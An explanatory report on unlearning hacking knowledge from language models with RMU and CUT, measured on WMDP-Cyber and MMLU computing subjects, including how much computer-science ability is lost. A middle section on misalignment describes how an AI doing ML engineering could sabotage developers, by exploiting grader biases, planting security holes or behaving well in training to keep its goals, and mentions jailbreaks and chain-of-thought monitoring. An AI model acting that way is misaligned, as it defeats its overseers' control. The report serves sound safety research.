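# Loss of computer-science ability when cybersecurity knowledge is unlearned from language models

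## Why removing cyber knowledge may cost computer-science ability

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, altered a language model until its score on hacking questions fell to little better than chance. The altered model kept its general computer-science ability but lost much of its ability in introductory computer security.

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. In the process, the model picks up what the text contains, including French, tax law and how to break into a server. The field of machine unlearning studies how to change a trained model's weights so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, a chosen body of knowledge. Developers are interested because one model serves all its users, and some of its knowledge could help one of them attack a power grid. If unlearning also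 removes useful knowledge, they need to know how much.

### Unlearning, refusal and filtering

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can find and delete a fact in a model's weights the way one deletes a row from a database. The dependable way to remove a document's influence is to train a new model without it, which researchers call the "gold standard". Even then, the new model may infer much of what the document contained from the remaining text. Retraining is usually too expensive for large models, so most unlearning methods for language models instead apply a comparatively short bout of extra training to a finished model.

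Machine unlearning grew out of privacy law. European rules let people demand that a company erase their data, and computer scientists wondered whether they could remove one person's records from a model without retraining it from scratch. Those records are a list of known items, whereas hacking skill is a pattern that a model learns from a great many documents, most of them innocent. Bogen and colleagues see no obvious way to turn "forget this skill" into a precise task for an algorithm.

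Most developers rely first on refusal training, which is simpler than unlearning. They train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines similar requests. The knowledge remains in the model, and a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around the training, can still bring it out. Li and colleagues' main argument for unlearning is that a jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model lacks.

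Data filtering removes unwanted material from the training text before the model learns from it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter for biological threats in which hand-written rules and machine-learning classifiers flag documents for removal. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that a filter must catch almost every document that teaches the unwanted ability, and that if the ability remains after training, the developer faces an expensive retraining. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) says the difficulty of filtering lies in labeling an enormous number of documents correctly. In explaining why it had tried filtering, Anthropic argued in 2025 that unlearning methods can have difficulty removing harmful content without impairing other capabilities, which is the problem Li and colleagues had with computer security.

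The definition of unlearning above includes the phrase "has, or no longer shows" because researchers dispute whether current methods remove knowledge from a model or only stop the model from showing it. Siddiqui and colleagues call the first removal and the second suppression. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) proposed distinguishing the two by retraining the model on some of a set of unrelated facts it should have lost, then checking whether it improves on the others. Because the facts are unrelated, learning some should not help with the rest, so an improvement means that the rest were still in the weights.

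### Forget sets, retain sets and collateral loss

To specify what a model should unlearn, a developer supplies a forget set of texts that exemplify the unwanted knowledge and a retain set of texts that exemplify what the model should keep. For hacking, Li and colleagues built their forget set from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and documents. They searched for phrases such as "firewall bypass" and "firmware extraction", had another language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for offensive technical detail, and kept only passages rated 9 or higher. Their retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The unlearning method, RMU, disrupts the model's internal activity on the forget set while holding it steady on the retain set.

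Both sets are samples. Nobody could collect every text from which a model might learn to hack. Li and colleagues wanted the model to forget the whole subject, so their method has to generalise from limited examples. But a passage about exploiting a memory bug also contains general knowledge about computer memory, and the model may forget that too. How far the forgetting spreads depends on how knowledge is organised in the model, which the developer can control only loosely. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that knowledge in these models is entangled, which makes the side effects of removing any of it hard to predict.

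Collateral loss is a fall in ability that the developer did not intend. To measure it, developers need separate tests of the knowledge they want to remove and the knowledge they want to keep.

### WMDP-Cyber, the test of what should go

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and the data company Scale AI convened the group behind it, more than twenty academic institutions, technical consultants and industry partners. At the time, AI companies and governments mostly tested models for dangerous abilities in private, often by hand and on a few specific scenarios, which left outside researchers with nothing to work on. The consortium spent over $200,000 writing 3,668 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, had at least two experts from different organisations check each one, and published the lot. (The first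 release, which the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* summarises, had 4,157 questions and an earlier unlearning method called CUT, so figures from early 2024 do not always match later ones.)

The cybersecurity part, WMDP-Cyber, has 1,987 questions that follow an attack from scouting the target to keeping control of a machine after the break-in. It roughly measures how much hazardous knowledge a model has, and researchers who work on unlearning try to lower a model's score on it. Li and colleagues caution that although a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge an attacker would want, a high score does not prove a model dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into an attack.

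The benchmark is called a proxy because it tests knowledge related to dangerous capabilities, since a public exam on how to bring down a power grid would also teach people how to do it. It divides knowledge into three levels of hazard. In computing, the lowest level is knowledge everyone should be free to have, such as the fact that ransomware is a type of malware, and the highest is the ability to attack critical infrastructure. The questions come from the middle level, which includes reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its compiled form) and the groundwork for finding vulnerabilities. They are meant to cover precursors, neighbours and components of the truly dangerous material. For instance, a cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a means of infection, so a model that doesn't know about these parts should be of little help to someone building one. Among components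 with both offensive and defensive uses, the benchmark favours those used mainly for attack.

This design depends on forgetting spreading, because removing the middle level, components, reduces the danger only if much of the top level, weapons, is lost too. But if forgetting can spread up from components to weapons, it can presumably also spread down to textbook computer science, and we would be lucky if it spread only upwards.

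Li and colleagues recognised that this risk was greater for computing than for biology. Knowledge of historical bioweapons programmes, they argue, could be removed from a model without much harm to medicine. But most cybersecurity knowledge is useful to both attackers and defenders. They concluded that the biology questions might be the better guide for removing knowledge, while the cyber questions remained useful for measuring it. They did not try unlearning chemistry, because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

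### Two MMLU subjects, the test of what should stay

For the other test, Li and colleagues used an existing exam, MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2021). Students gathered its questions from free online sources, including practice papers for professional exams. Its 57 subjects range from US history to virology.

MMLU and WMDP share a format. Each question comes with four possible answers, one of them right, and the researchers take whichever of the letters A to D the model rates most probable. A model that knows nothing and guesses will get about a quarter right. This 25% is the chance level, and it is the practical floor of the scale, which affects how one should read a loss. Suppose a model falls from 75% to 50% (invented numbers). That looks like a third of its knowledge. But guessing would have earned 25 of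 the original 75 points, so the model had 50 points of real knowledge to lose and lost half of them. In general:

$$\text{share of above-chance accuracy lost} = \frac{\text{score before} - \text{score after}}{\text{score before} - 25}$$

The overall MMLU score barely reflects damage to a single subject. Computer Security accounts for 100 of the 14,079 test questions, so a model could fall from a perfect score to zero on that subject and its accuracy over all the questions would drop by less than one percentage point. Li and colleagues therefore also report scores on the subjects closest to the knowledge they were removing, which for hacking are College Computer Science and Computer Security. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) counts 100 test questions in each, so one question is worth one percentage point of a subject's score.

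College Computer Science covers algorithms, systems, graphs and recursion. A sample question involves calculating how much of a shared data channel's capacity one of several processors would use. Computer Security covers cryptography, malware, side channels (secrets that leak through timing or power use) and fuzzing. Defenders need to know the answer to its sample question at least as much as attackers do. The question is about Heartbleed, a bug that let attackers read secrets from a server's memory, and why anti-virus scanners would not have noticed anyone exploiting it.

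Some of any fall in MMLU's Computer Security score may be intended, because the subject overlaps with the forget set. It lists fuzzing (feeding a program malformed or random input until something breaks) as a topic, and "fuzzing tutorial" was one of the phrases Li and colleagues searched for when they collected that set. A fall in College Computer Science is much harder to explain that way, because the unlearning was not meant to remove topics such as recursion.

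### Misuse, misalignment and the model that does the engineering

WMDP is concerned with misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm. Misalignment is a separate risk, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, whether or not a user has asked it to. Reducing one risk does not necessarily reduce the other. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) observes that the wrong people can direct a model that reliably does what it is told. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) therefore plans for the two separately. It proposes to counter misuse by blocking malicious actors from dangerous capabilities, and misalignment by understanding why a system acts as it does and hardening the environments in which it acts.

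Removing knowledge could help with either, but it has to accomplish different things in each case. In the misuse case, the adversary is outside the model, and the developer can give different customers different versions. Li and colleagues suggest giving ordinary users the model with the hacking knowledge removed and vetted security professionals the full version. Collateral loss is then a fixable nuisance, because the people who most need the missing knowledge can apply for access to it.

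Screening customers doesn't protect against a misaligned model, because the model itself is the adversary and may be at work inside the developer's own network. Suppressing its knowledge is weak protection if an unusual prompt can undo the suppression, since the model can produce unusual trains of thought by itself. Removing the knowledge doesn't fully solve the problem either, as Barez and colleagues warn that a model may reconstruct what it lost by recombining harmless knowledge that it kept.

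Fabien Roger nevertheless argues for removing knowledge from models in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024), an essay that accompanied his paper with Deeb. Some knowledge, such as virology, is very hard to rediscover. A capable model could work out other knowledge again given time, but it would probably have to do so in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts, where a monitor might catch it. Roger would remove known software vulnerabilities, persuasion strategies, most facts about the AI's own situation, and everything about what a misaligned AI could do to gain power. He would let models that work on cybersecurity keep the vulnerabilities, and models that do research on misalignment keep the material on misalignment. He also concedes that removal cannot stop a model from putting permitted knowledge to a forbidden use, or from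 relearning forbidden material that someone shows it.

Those exceptions cause the most difficulty for machine-learning engineering, the work of building, training, debugging and testing machine-learning models. An AI that does this work may help build its own successors. If it is misaligned, it could damage the work, or shape the models it helps build, against its developers' wishes. Barez and colleagues list some of the ways researchers worry this could happen, including exploiting the known biases of the people who grade the AI, planting security holes in code, and behaving well in training so that nobody changes its goals. This report uses "sabotage-relevant knowledge" to mean any knowledge that would help an AI do such things.

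Some of the knowledge an AI could use against its developer looks easy to remove. An AI can probably debug a training run without knowing who runs the company or how the company stands with its government. But much of the rest seems necessary for the job. An engineer who can recognise corrupted training data knows most of what is needed to produce it, and one who can write a good test for hidden misbehaviour has a fair idea of what a bad test would miss. When the concern is misuse, a developer can give the full model to trusted users who need it. That doesn't help here, because the system that needs the knowledge is the one the developer is worried about, so any unintended loss of skill would affect its work. How much knowledge a developer can remove without doing too much damage depends on how far forgetting spreads to related ordinary skills. In computing, researchers have begun to measure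 this spread for hacking knowledge.

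## How the unlearning update works and where the loss enters

RMU works on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Unlike the model's weights, activations change from one text to another. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It passes each list through a stack of layers, and each layer revises the list based on the earlier tokens. Zephyr-7B, a small open model on which Li and colleagues tested their method, has 32 layers. The model predicts the next token from the last layer's list for the latest token.

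*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) contrasts RMU, which changes the model's internal state, with the many unlearning methods that train the model to assign a lower probability to the forget-set text. In RMU, the developer picks a fairly early layer and trains the model until its activations there turn to noise on hacking text and stay unchanged on other text. The later layers then receive only noise when the text is about hacking. Researchers still use RMU as a baseline, for instance in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026).

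### Collecting the hacking text

Li and colleagues searched GitHub for phrases that name attacks, such as "data exfiltration" (smuggling data out of a network) and "evading detection", but also for techniques and tools that defenders and ordinary engineers use too. Network administrators use "network sniffing" (recording the traffic on a network) to look for faults. "Dynamic analysis" means studying a program by running it, and JTAG is a standard connection for testing circuit boards. Searches for these terms will return plenty of harmless material.

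Li and colleagues relied on the rating step, with its cut-off of 9 out of 10, to remove text that was not offensive. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct rated the passages using fairly strict criteria. A passage counted as offensive only if it contained procedures, details or code that would let a reader carry out an attack. A textbook extract about hacking did not count unless it gave clear enough instructions by itself.

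The forget set nominally holds attack instructions and no introductory security text, so a model that unlearned only what was distinctive about these passages would still know what a firewall is. But each rating covers a whole passage. A tutorial on extracting a router's firmware (the software built into the device) could score 10 and still consist mostly of electronics-course material, such as which pin is the ground or how to open a serial connection. Li and colleagues did not mark the dangerous sentences within a passage, and RMU treats every token in it alike.

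The biology forget set matched the WMDP questions more closely than the hacking set did, because it included the papers that the question writers had drawn on. The hacking set contained passages on the same topics as the questions. The questions themselves were not used for unlearning in either subject.

### The forget loss and the retain loss

In machine learning, a "loss" is a number that training is meant to reduce, not a loss of ability. RMU uses two losses.

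Before training starts, the developer makes a frozen copy of the model and draws a random vector $u$. This is a list of numbers as long as the activations, drawn at random between 0 and 1 and scaled so that the vector has length 1. The developer also chooses a size, $c$. The vector $c \cdot u$ stays fixed from then on, and the forget loss measures how far the activations on hacking text are from it:

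$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{n_f}\sum_{t \in x_f} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c \cdot u \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $x_f$ is a passage from the forget set, $n_f$ is the number of tokens in it, and $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the activation for token $t$ at the chosen layer of the model being trained. The double bars denote the length of the difference, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over passages. The target is the same for every token regardless of the passage's content, so "the" in a tutorial on network sniffing has the same target as "exploit" in a tutorial on firmware.

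The retain loss measures how far the activations on other text have moved from where they were in the frozen copy:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{n_r}\sum_{t \in x_r} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \rVert^2\right]$$

Training minimises a weighted sum of the two, in which the developer chooses the weight $\alpha$:

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \, L_{\text{retain}}$$

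At each step, the program runs a few forget-set passages through the model as far as the chosen layer and computes the forget loss. It then runs a few retain-set passages through both copies of the model and computes the retain loss. Finally, it adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the sum of the two losses fastest. To remove biology as well as hacking, Li and colleagues alternated between the two subjects. They found they could compute both losses at a single layer and update only that layer and the two before it, which saves a lot of memory.

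Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, repeated the procedure on Zephyr-7B. They took the activations at layer 7, so that only layers 5, 6 and 7 changed, and set $c$ to 6.5 and $\alpha$ to 1,200. They made 500 updates with four passages in each batch, so unlearning hacking took at most 2,000 passages about it. Each hacking passage was cut off at 768 tokens.

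An $\alpha$ of 1,200 heavily penalizes changes to the activations on retain text. Suppose that an activation on hacking text starts out small compared with 6.5. Its squared distance from the target is then roughly 6.5², or 42. If the activations on retain text drifted by a distance of only 0.19, the penalty would be 1,200 × 0.19², or 43, about as much as the entire initial forget loss. In effect, training can move the activations on hacking text a long way only if those on retain text hardly move.

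But this protection extends only to text like that in the retain set. Neither loss applies to a textbook paragraph about how routers work if nothing like it is in either set. The update can still change the model's activations on that paragraph, causing collateral loss of ability, if the changed weights process it more like a hacking tutorial than like the retain text.

### Why noise in one layer ruins the answer

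RMU doesn't change the later layers, which were trained to process ordinary activations. On hacking text, these layers now receive altered activations. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes this as flooding the model's internal state with "junk".

Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues worked out what this does to the answer. Suppose that training has succeeded, so that every token of a hacking text has the activation $c \cdot u + \varepsilon$ at the chosen layer, where $\varepsilon$ is a small random error. Write $g$ for everything the later layers do, and $W$ for the last step, which gives every possible next token a score. If the error is small, the scores are approximately

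$$W\left(g(c \cdot u) + \nabla g(c \cdot u)^{\top} \varepsilon\right)$$

The first term is the same for all hacking texts, because $c$ and $u$ are fixed. The second is the random error after the later layers have stretched or shrunk it. Neither term contains information about the question, so a model in this state has no basis for preferring the right answer and should produce wrong answers or nonsense with little confidence. To test the prediction of low confidence, the researchers gave Zephyr-7B the 3,260 biology and hacking questions from WMDP before and after RMU, let it write 30 tokens in reply to each, and recorded the score of the top-rated token each time. These scores were generally lower after unlearning. However, the derivation assumes that unlearning succeeds completely, and a real model will fall short of that on many texts.

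When Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues raised the target size, $c$, the model's WMDP scores fell further, but its MMLU scores also fell significantly. With $c$ at 6.5, RMU worked when they applied it at any layer from 3 to 10, but did little from layer 11 onwards. Activations grow longer as they move through the model, and in the later layers they were already longer than 6.5 at the start, so the forget loss never settled. Developers find workable values by trying many combinations and checking both tests, so the collateral loss depends partly on which combination they accept.

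### From CUT to RMU

The paper's first release used a method called CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning). RMU had replaced CUT by the summer of 2024, when Li and colleagues published the paper in the proceedings of ICML, a machine-learning conference.

CUT had the same retain loss and the same weighted sum, and it also changed three layers. Its forget loss had a more meaningful target, because Li and colleagues wanted the model to handle hacking text the way a beginner would. They gave the frozen model two sentences, "You are a novice at penetration testing" and "You are an expert at penetration testing" (penetration testing means breaking into a system with the owner's permission), and subtracted the activations for the second from those for the first:

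$$h = M_{\text{frozen}}(\text{novice}) - M_{\text{frozen}}(\text{expert})$$

The difference $h$ should point from expertise towards ignorance. They computed one such vector for each of six hacking keywords, which included "malware analysis" and "reverse engineering". At every step, CUT picked one of the vectors at random and trained the model towards its original activation plus a multiple of that vector:

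$$L_{\text{forget}}^{\text{CUT}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(x_f) - (M_{\text{frozen}}(x_f) + c \cdot h) \rVert^2$$

RMU replaced CUT's novice direction with a random one and dropped the original activation from the target. CUT's target for each passage was the original activation plus a shift, whereas RMU uses the same target for everything in the forget set.

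Later results give little support to Li and colleagues' argument for CUT, which was that steering towards a novice would be more precise than steering in a generic direction. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Huu-Tien, Thanh-Tung and colleagues (2025) tried a hybrid that kept CUT's form, the old activation plus a shift, but made the shift random. On Zephyr-7B, the hybrid came within a quarter of a percentage point of RMU on both WMDP and MMLU. So the direction apparently doesn't need to be meaningful if the disturbance is large enough, and RMU is the simpler way to produce such a disturbance.

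A model that had truly become a novice at hacking would keep what novices know, such as what a firewall is for, and this would limit the collateral loss. A noise target sets no such limit. However, Li and colleagues reported that even CUT, which was designed to make the model act like a novice, removed introductory knowledge of computer security.

CUT's settings are on a different scale from RMU's. Li and colleagues set $c$ to 50, and $\alpha$ to 5,000 for Zephyr-7B but 7 for Yi-34B, a model with about five times as many weights. Because $\alpha$ differs about 700-fold between the two models, a setting that spares computer science in one model can't be expected to do so in another. Li and colleagues changed only the MLPs in each layer, which they took to be where a model stores its knowledge.

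### A harmless sentence

An invented sentence shows how the damage could reach ordinary text: "The technician captured packets on port 80 to find out why the page loaded slowly." Nobody has traced this sentence through an unlearned model, so what follows only illustrates the mechanism.

RMU doesn't change the first four layers, so they process the sentence as before. The changed weights are in layers 5 to 7. The activations for "The technician" probably stay close to their old values, because the phrase resembles nothing in particular in the forget set. But tutorials on network sniffing are full of words like "captured packets on port 80". In training, activations like these were paired with the target $c \cdot u$, and the changed weights may push them towards it here too. The layers from 8 onwards would then receive partly corrupted activations. This could also affect later tokens, since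 the model interprets each token in the light of the earlier ones. If somebody asks what the technician wanted to know, the model may get it wrong, even though the end of the sentence states the answer plainly and the answer has nothing to do with an attack.

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) gives evidence for this kind of spread. It reports that RMU is highly sensitive to keywords, and that once the model has detected a hazardous concept, its activations are distorted for all the tokens that follow. To measure how this can affect harmless questions, Huu-Tien, Thanh-Tung and colleagues replaced one wrong answer in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2" and left the right answer in place. The term, which is the name of the virus that causes Covid, is common in the biology forget set. In an anatomy question about a compressed facial nerve, for example, it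 replaced one of the four possible symptoms.

If anything, this makes the exam easier, because anyone who understands the question can rule out the virus. The original Zephyr-7B improved slightly, from 58.4% to 59.8%. After RMU, the model scored 56.8% on the normal exam and 47.3% on the altered one, so one irrelevant word per question reduced its above-chance accuracy by about 30%. The researchers also found that models did worse on the altered exam the larger $c$ was. They compare the forget-set word to a backdoor trigger, a hidden cue that an attacker trains into a model to make it misbehave, except that here the developer put it there by accident.

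The result does not apply directly to the technician. A virus's name is rare and distinctive, so a model can easily learn to associate it with the forget set. "Port" and "packet" also appear in harmless text, so each presumably has a weaker effect, but a paragraph about networking contains many such words. The experiment makes the mechanism plausible but does not measure how much it lowers scores on a computing exam.

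### Why the retain set was Wikipedia

The obvious remedy is to fill the retain set with ordinary computing text, so that the retain loss limits changes to the model's handling of topics such as packets and ports. Li and colleagues collected such a set by searching GitHub again, this time for "data structures", "databases", "computer architecture", "operating systems", "web development" and "systems programming".

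The researchers then used Wikitext as the retain text instead of text similar to the forget text, because they had found that the method worked better when the two were quite different. They thought that similar text taught the model the removed material again. This choice probably matters more for computer science than any of their other design choices.

The formulas suggest how the relearning could happen. An operating-systems manual explains how a program lays out its memory, how it requests services from the system, and what goes wrong when it writes past the end of its reserved space. A tutorial on exploiting memory bugs covers much the same material before describing the attack. If the manual is in the retain set and the tutorial is in the forget set, the same three layers are trained both to turn nearly identical activations into noise and to leave them unchanged. The result is a compromise,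 and a large $\alpha$ shifts it towards keeping the old activations, along with the hacking knowledge that depends on them.

One experiment in the first version of the paper might have settled whether ordinary computing text restores hacking knowledge, but the paper describes the training data inconsistently. Li and colleagues applied CUT to Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr-7B derives, and then trained it further, after which its WMDP-Cyber score recovered. The further training used the retain corpus of harmless computing passages according to the main text, but the forget set according to the caption of the accompanying graph. The experiment strongly supports their explanation if the main text is right. Otherwise, it shows only that a model can relearn hacking from hacking tutorials, which is to be expected.

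Wikitext avoids the conflict because it contains so little about computing. Huu-Tien, Thanh-Tung and colleagues, who followed the same procedure, used only the test portion of the smaller edition of Wikitext. In a general encyclopedia, "port" is more likely to mean a harbour than a number on a network connection. The retain loss therefore protects knowledge of history and geography well but does little to separate hacking from ordinary computing. Li and colleagues acknowledged that, with Wikitext as the retain set, the method cannot determine exactly what to unlearn and what to keep. They published the unused computing passages in the hope that someone would find a method that could use them.

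Poor retain data may not fully explain the damage to the model's computer-security ability, because better data existed and using it made the unlearning less effective. If Li and colleagues are right about the reason, hacking and ordinary computing share so much of the model's early processing that RMU, at least, could not disrupt knowledge of hacking while fully protecting knowledge of ordinary computing.

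## Losses measured in the WMDP experiments

In 2024, Li and colleagues applied RMU to the open models Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B. All three then scored within six points of chance on WMDP-Cyber. They also lost between 20 and 38 points on MMLU's Computer Security subject, while their College Computer Science scores changed by at most six points, and one rose.

The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly before and after unlearning. The last five rows come from the paper's first release, which compared CUT, the forerunner of RMU, with three methods from other researchers.

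| Model and method | WMDP-Cyber | Computer Security | College Computer Science | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 44.0 → 28.2 | 65 → 45 | 50 → 49 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B, RMU | 49.7 → 29.0 | 84 → 46 | 63 → 57 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, RMU | 52.0 → 30.8 | 80 → 58 | 64 → 67 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| Zephyr-7B, CUT | 42.9 → 24.9 | 63 → 50 | 50 → 47 | 58.5 → 57.0 |
| Yi-34B, CUT | 45.8 → 29.2 | 84 → 46 | 67 → 52 | 72.9 → 69.0 |
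| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 42.9 → 38.2 | 63 → 50 | 50 → 45 | 58.5 → 45.2 |
| Zephyr-7B, SCRUB | 42.9 → 37.3 | 63 → 62 | 50 → 49 | 58.5 → 51.9 |
| Zephyr-7B, SSD | 42.9 → 34.0 | 63 → 55 | 50 → 38 | 58.5 → 41.5 |

The scores before unlearning differ a little between the two releases. This is unsurprising for WMDP-Cyber, which had 2,225 questions in the first release and has 1,987 in the final one. But MMLU did not change, and Yi-34B still scored 67% on College Computer Science before unlearning in one release and 63% in the other. Li and colleagues ran the exams through a standard testing program because a model's answers depend on how the prompt is laid out, and presumably some such detail changed. This four-point difference matters when interpreting Yi's six-point fall under RMU.

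### The three older methods

LLMU trains a model to assign low probability to the forget-set text and to produce unrelated text in its place. SCRUB freezes one copy of the model and trains another so that its outputs differ from the frozen copy's on the forget set and match them on the retain set. SSD identifies weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set and shrinks them. SCRUB and SSD were originally methods for image classifiers, so Li and colleagues adapted them to text. They tried 36 combinations of settings for LLMU and 36 for SSD.

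None of these methods removed much hacking knowledge from Zephyr-7B, whose WMDP-Cyber score never fell below 34%. Two of them badly damaged the model's other abilities. SSD lowered its overall MMLU score by 17 points and its College Computer Science score by 12. LLMU lowered its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability in which GPT-4 grades replies from 1 to 10, from 7.33 to 1.00, the lowest possible score. With CUT, the model scored 7.20.

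SCRUB is harder to judge because the first release gives two sets of results for it. The summary in the main text has an MT-Bench score of 7.09 and an MMLU score of 53.7%, but the full table in the appendix has 1.43 and 51.9%. The two sets may come from different settings. Either way, SCRUB spared the two computing subjects but left the model with most of its hacking knowledge, and any method can protect computer science by removing very little. The loss of computer-science ability is therefore meaningful only for RMU and CUT, which removed most of what WMDP-Cyber measures.

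### The share of above-chance accuracy lost

The three models started from different scores, so their losses are easier to compare as shares of above-chance accuracy. For Yi-34B on Computer Security, the share lost is

$$\frac{84 - 46}{84 - 25} = \frac{38}{59} \approx 64\%$$

The same calculation gives a loss of 50% for Zephyr-7B (20 of 40 points) and 40% for Mixtral-8x7B (22 of 55). On College Computer Science, Yi lost 16% (6 of 38 points) and Zephyr lost 4% (1 of 25), while Mixtral gained 8% (3 points on top of 39). On WMDP-Cyber, where the aim was to lower scores, Yi lost 84%, Zephyr 83% and Mixtral 79%.

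These percentages have a simple interpretation. Suppose that unlearning reduces a model to guessing on a fraction $f$ of an exam's questions, regardless of whether the model knew the answers, and leaves the other questions alone. Then

$$\text{score after} = (1 - f) \times \text{score before} + f \times 25$$

and solving for $f$ gives exactly the share of above-chance accuracy lost. Yi's scores are what one would expect if RMU had left it guessing on 84 of every 100 hacking questions, 64 of every 100 Computer Security questions and 16 of every 100 College Computer Science questions. Real damage is surely messier. Some questions resemble the forget set more than others do, and a model can lose part of what it needs for a question and still pick the right letter.

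After RMU, Yi scored 46% on Computer Security and Zephyr scored 45%, although Yi had been 19 points ahead before unlearning. Zephyr, which has about a fifth as many weights, had originally scored 65%, so someone with ordinary security questions would have been better off using the original Zephyr than Yi after RMU.

CUT took Yi's Computer Security score down to the same 46%. It also cost Yi 15 points on College Computer Science, or 36% of its above-chance accuracy (15 of 42), by far the largest loss that either RMU or CUT caused in that subject. The main text of the first release nevertheless reported that CUT preserved college computer science. It relied on a graph of Zephyr-7B, which had lost only three points, and Yi's result appeared in the appendix. (Zephyr's WMDP-Cyber score under CUT, 24.9%, is just below the chance level, so the formula gives a loss slightly over 100%. A model that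 guesses will land below 25% about half the time.)

### Why the overall MMLU score barely moved

A developer who looked only at the overall MMLU score would have seen Yi-34B fall from 72.6% to 70.6%, a loss of 4% of its above-chance accuracy. Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B each lost about 3% of theirs.

EvalScope's *MMLU*, a documentation page for a testing program, lists 14,042 questions in its copy of the exam. The 38 security questions that Yi no longer got right therefore lowered its overall score by only 0.27 of a percentage point. If RMU had not lowered Yi's Computer Security score, Yi would have scored 70.9% overall instead of 70.6%. The drop would still be only 0.67 of a point if all 57 subjects counted equally.

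Yi's overall drop of two points amounts to about 280 questions, of which 44 were in the two computing subjects. The table in the first release shows some of the losses in other subjects, because it also covers the two MMLU subjects closest to the biology that Li and colleagues were removing. Under CUT, Yi fell from 56.6% to 27.7% on Virology (166 questions) and from 88.2% to 81.9% on College Biology (144 questions), a loss of about 57 right answers. It lost another 53 in computing, so these four subjects account for about 110 of the roughly 550 right answers lost overall.

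The other 440 or so came from 53 subjects for which the table has no separate scores. Spread evenly, they would be a loss of about three questions in every hundred. But the overall score doesn't show whether the loss was even, so one of those subjects could have lost as much as Computer Security without anyone noticing. Li and colleagues found the loss in Computer Security because they scored that subject separately. The table omits two other MMLU subjects that would have been useful here, High School Computer Science (100 questions) and Machine Learning (112 questions).

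### Which falls are larger than sampling error

A subject score based on 100 questions is imprecise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests treating an exam's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that someone could have asked about the subject. A different draw would have been slightly easier or harder for the model. The standard error measures how far a score typically strays for this reason. If $p$ is the fraction of questions answered correctly and $n$ is the number of questions,

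$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is 5 percentage points for a model that gets half of 100 questions right. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the same case to illustrate that a model with 52 correct answers out of 100 should not be judged better than one with 50. The error shrinks as a score approaches 100%, but it is still 3.7 points for Yi's 84% on Computer Security. On WMDP-Cyber, which has 1,987 questions, it is only about one point, so the three RMU models' scores of 28% to 31% are reliably above chance (25%), though close to it.

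To compare two scores, the simplest approach is to treat them as results from separate exams and combine their errors:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{before}}^2 + \text{SE}_{\text{after}}^2}$$

By convention, a difference between two scores is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 times their combined standard error, because chance alone would produce such a difference less than one time in twenty. Two scores near 50% on 100 questions have a combined standard error of about 7 points, so a fall has to be roughly 14 points or more to be significant.

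All three Computer Security losses under RMU pass, at 2.9 times the error for Zephyr, 3.5 times for Mixtral and 6.1 times for Yi. On College Computer Science, none of the RMU changes comes close to passing. Yi's six-point fall is 0.9 times its error, and Zephyr's one-point change is negligible. Mixtral's three-point gain is probably noise, since disrupting a model's knowledge of hacking and biology is unlikely to improve its computer science. Yi's 15-point fall under CUT passes narrowly, at 2.2 times its error.

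This test sets too high a threshold because each model answered the same questions before and after unlearning. If the sample of questions happened to be easy, it was easy both times, so much of the error cancels out. Miller recommends accounting for this by comparing the answers question by question, but Li and colleagues' table gives only totals, so readers have to approximate the paired error. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many exams, the error of a paired difference is about as large as the error of a single score. For the two computing subjects, that would make the error of the difference roughly 5 points instead of 7, and the threshold about 10 points instead of 14.

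Yi's six-point fall under RMU still doesn't reach the lower threshold, but SSD's 12-point fall on Zephyr now does. The 15-point fall under CUT looks more reliable, at about 3.2 times its error. Wang's rule comes from comparing different models with similar scores, and an unlearned model's answers may match its original's more closely than two unrelated models' answers match each other. If so, the true errors are even smaller.

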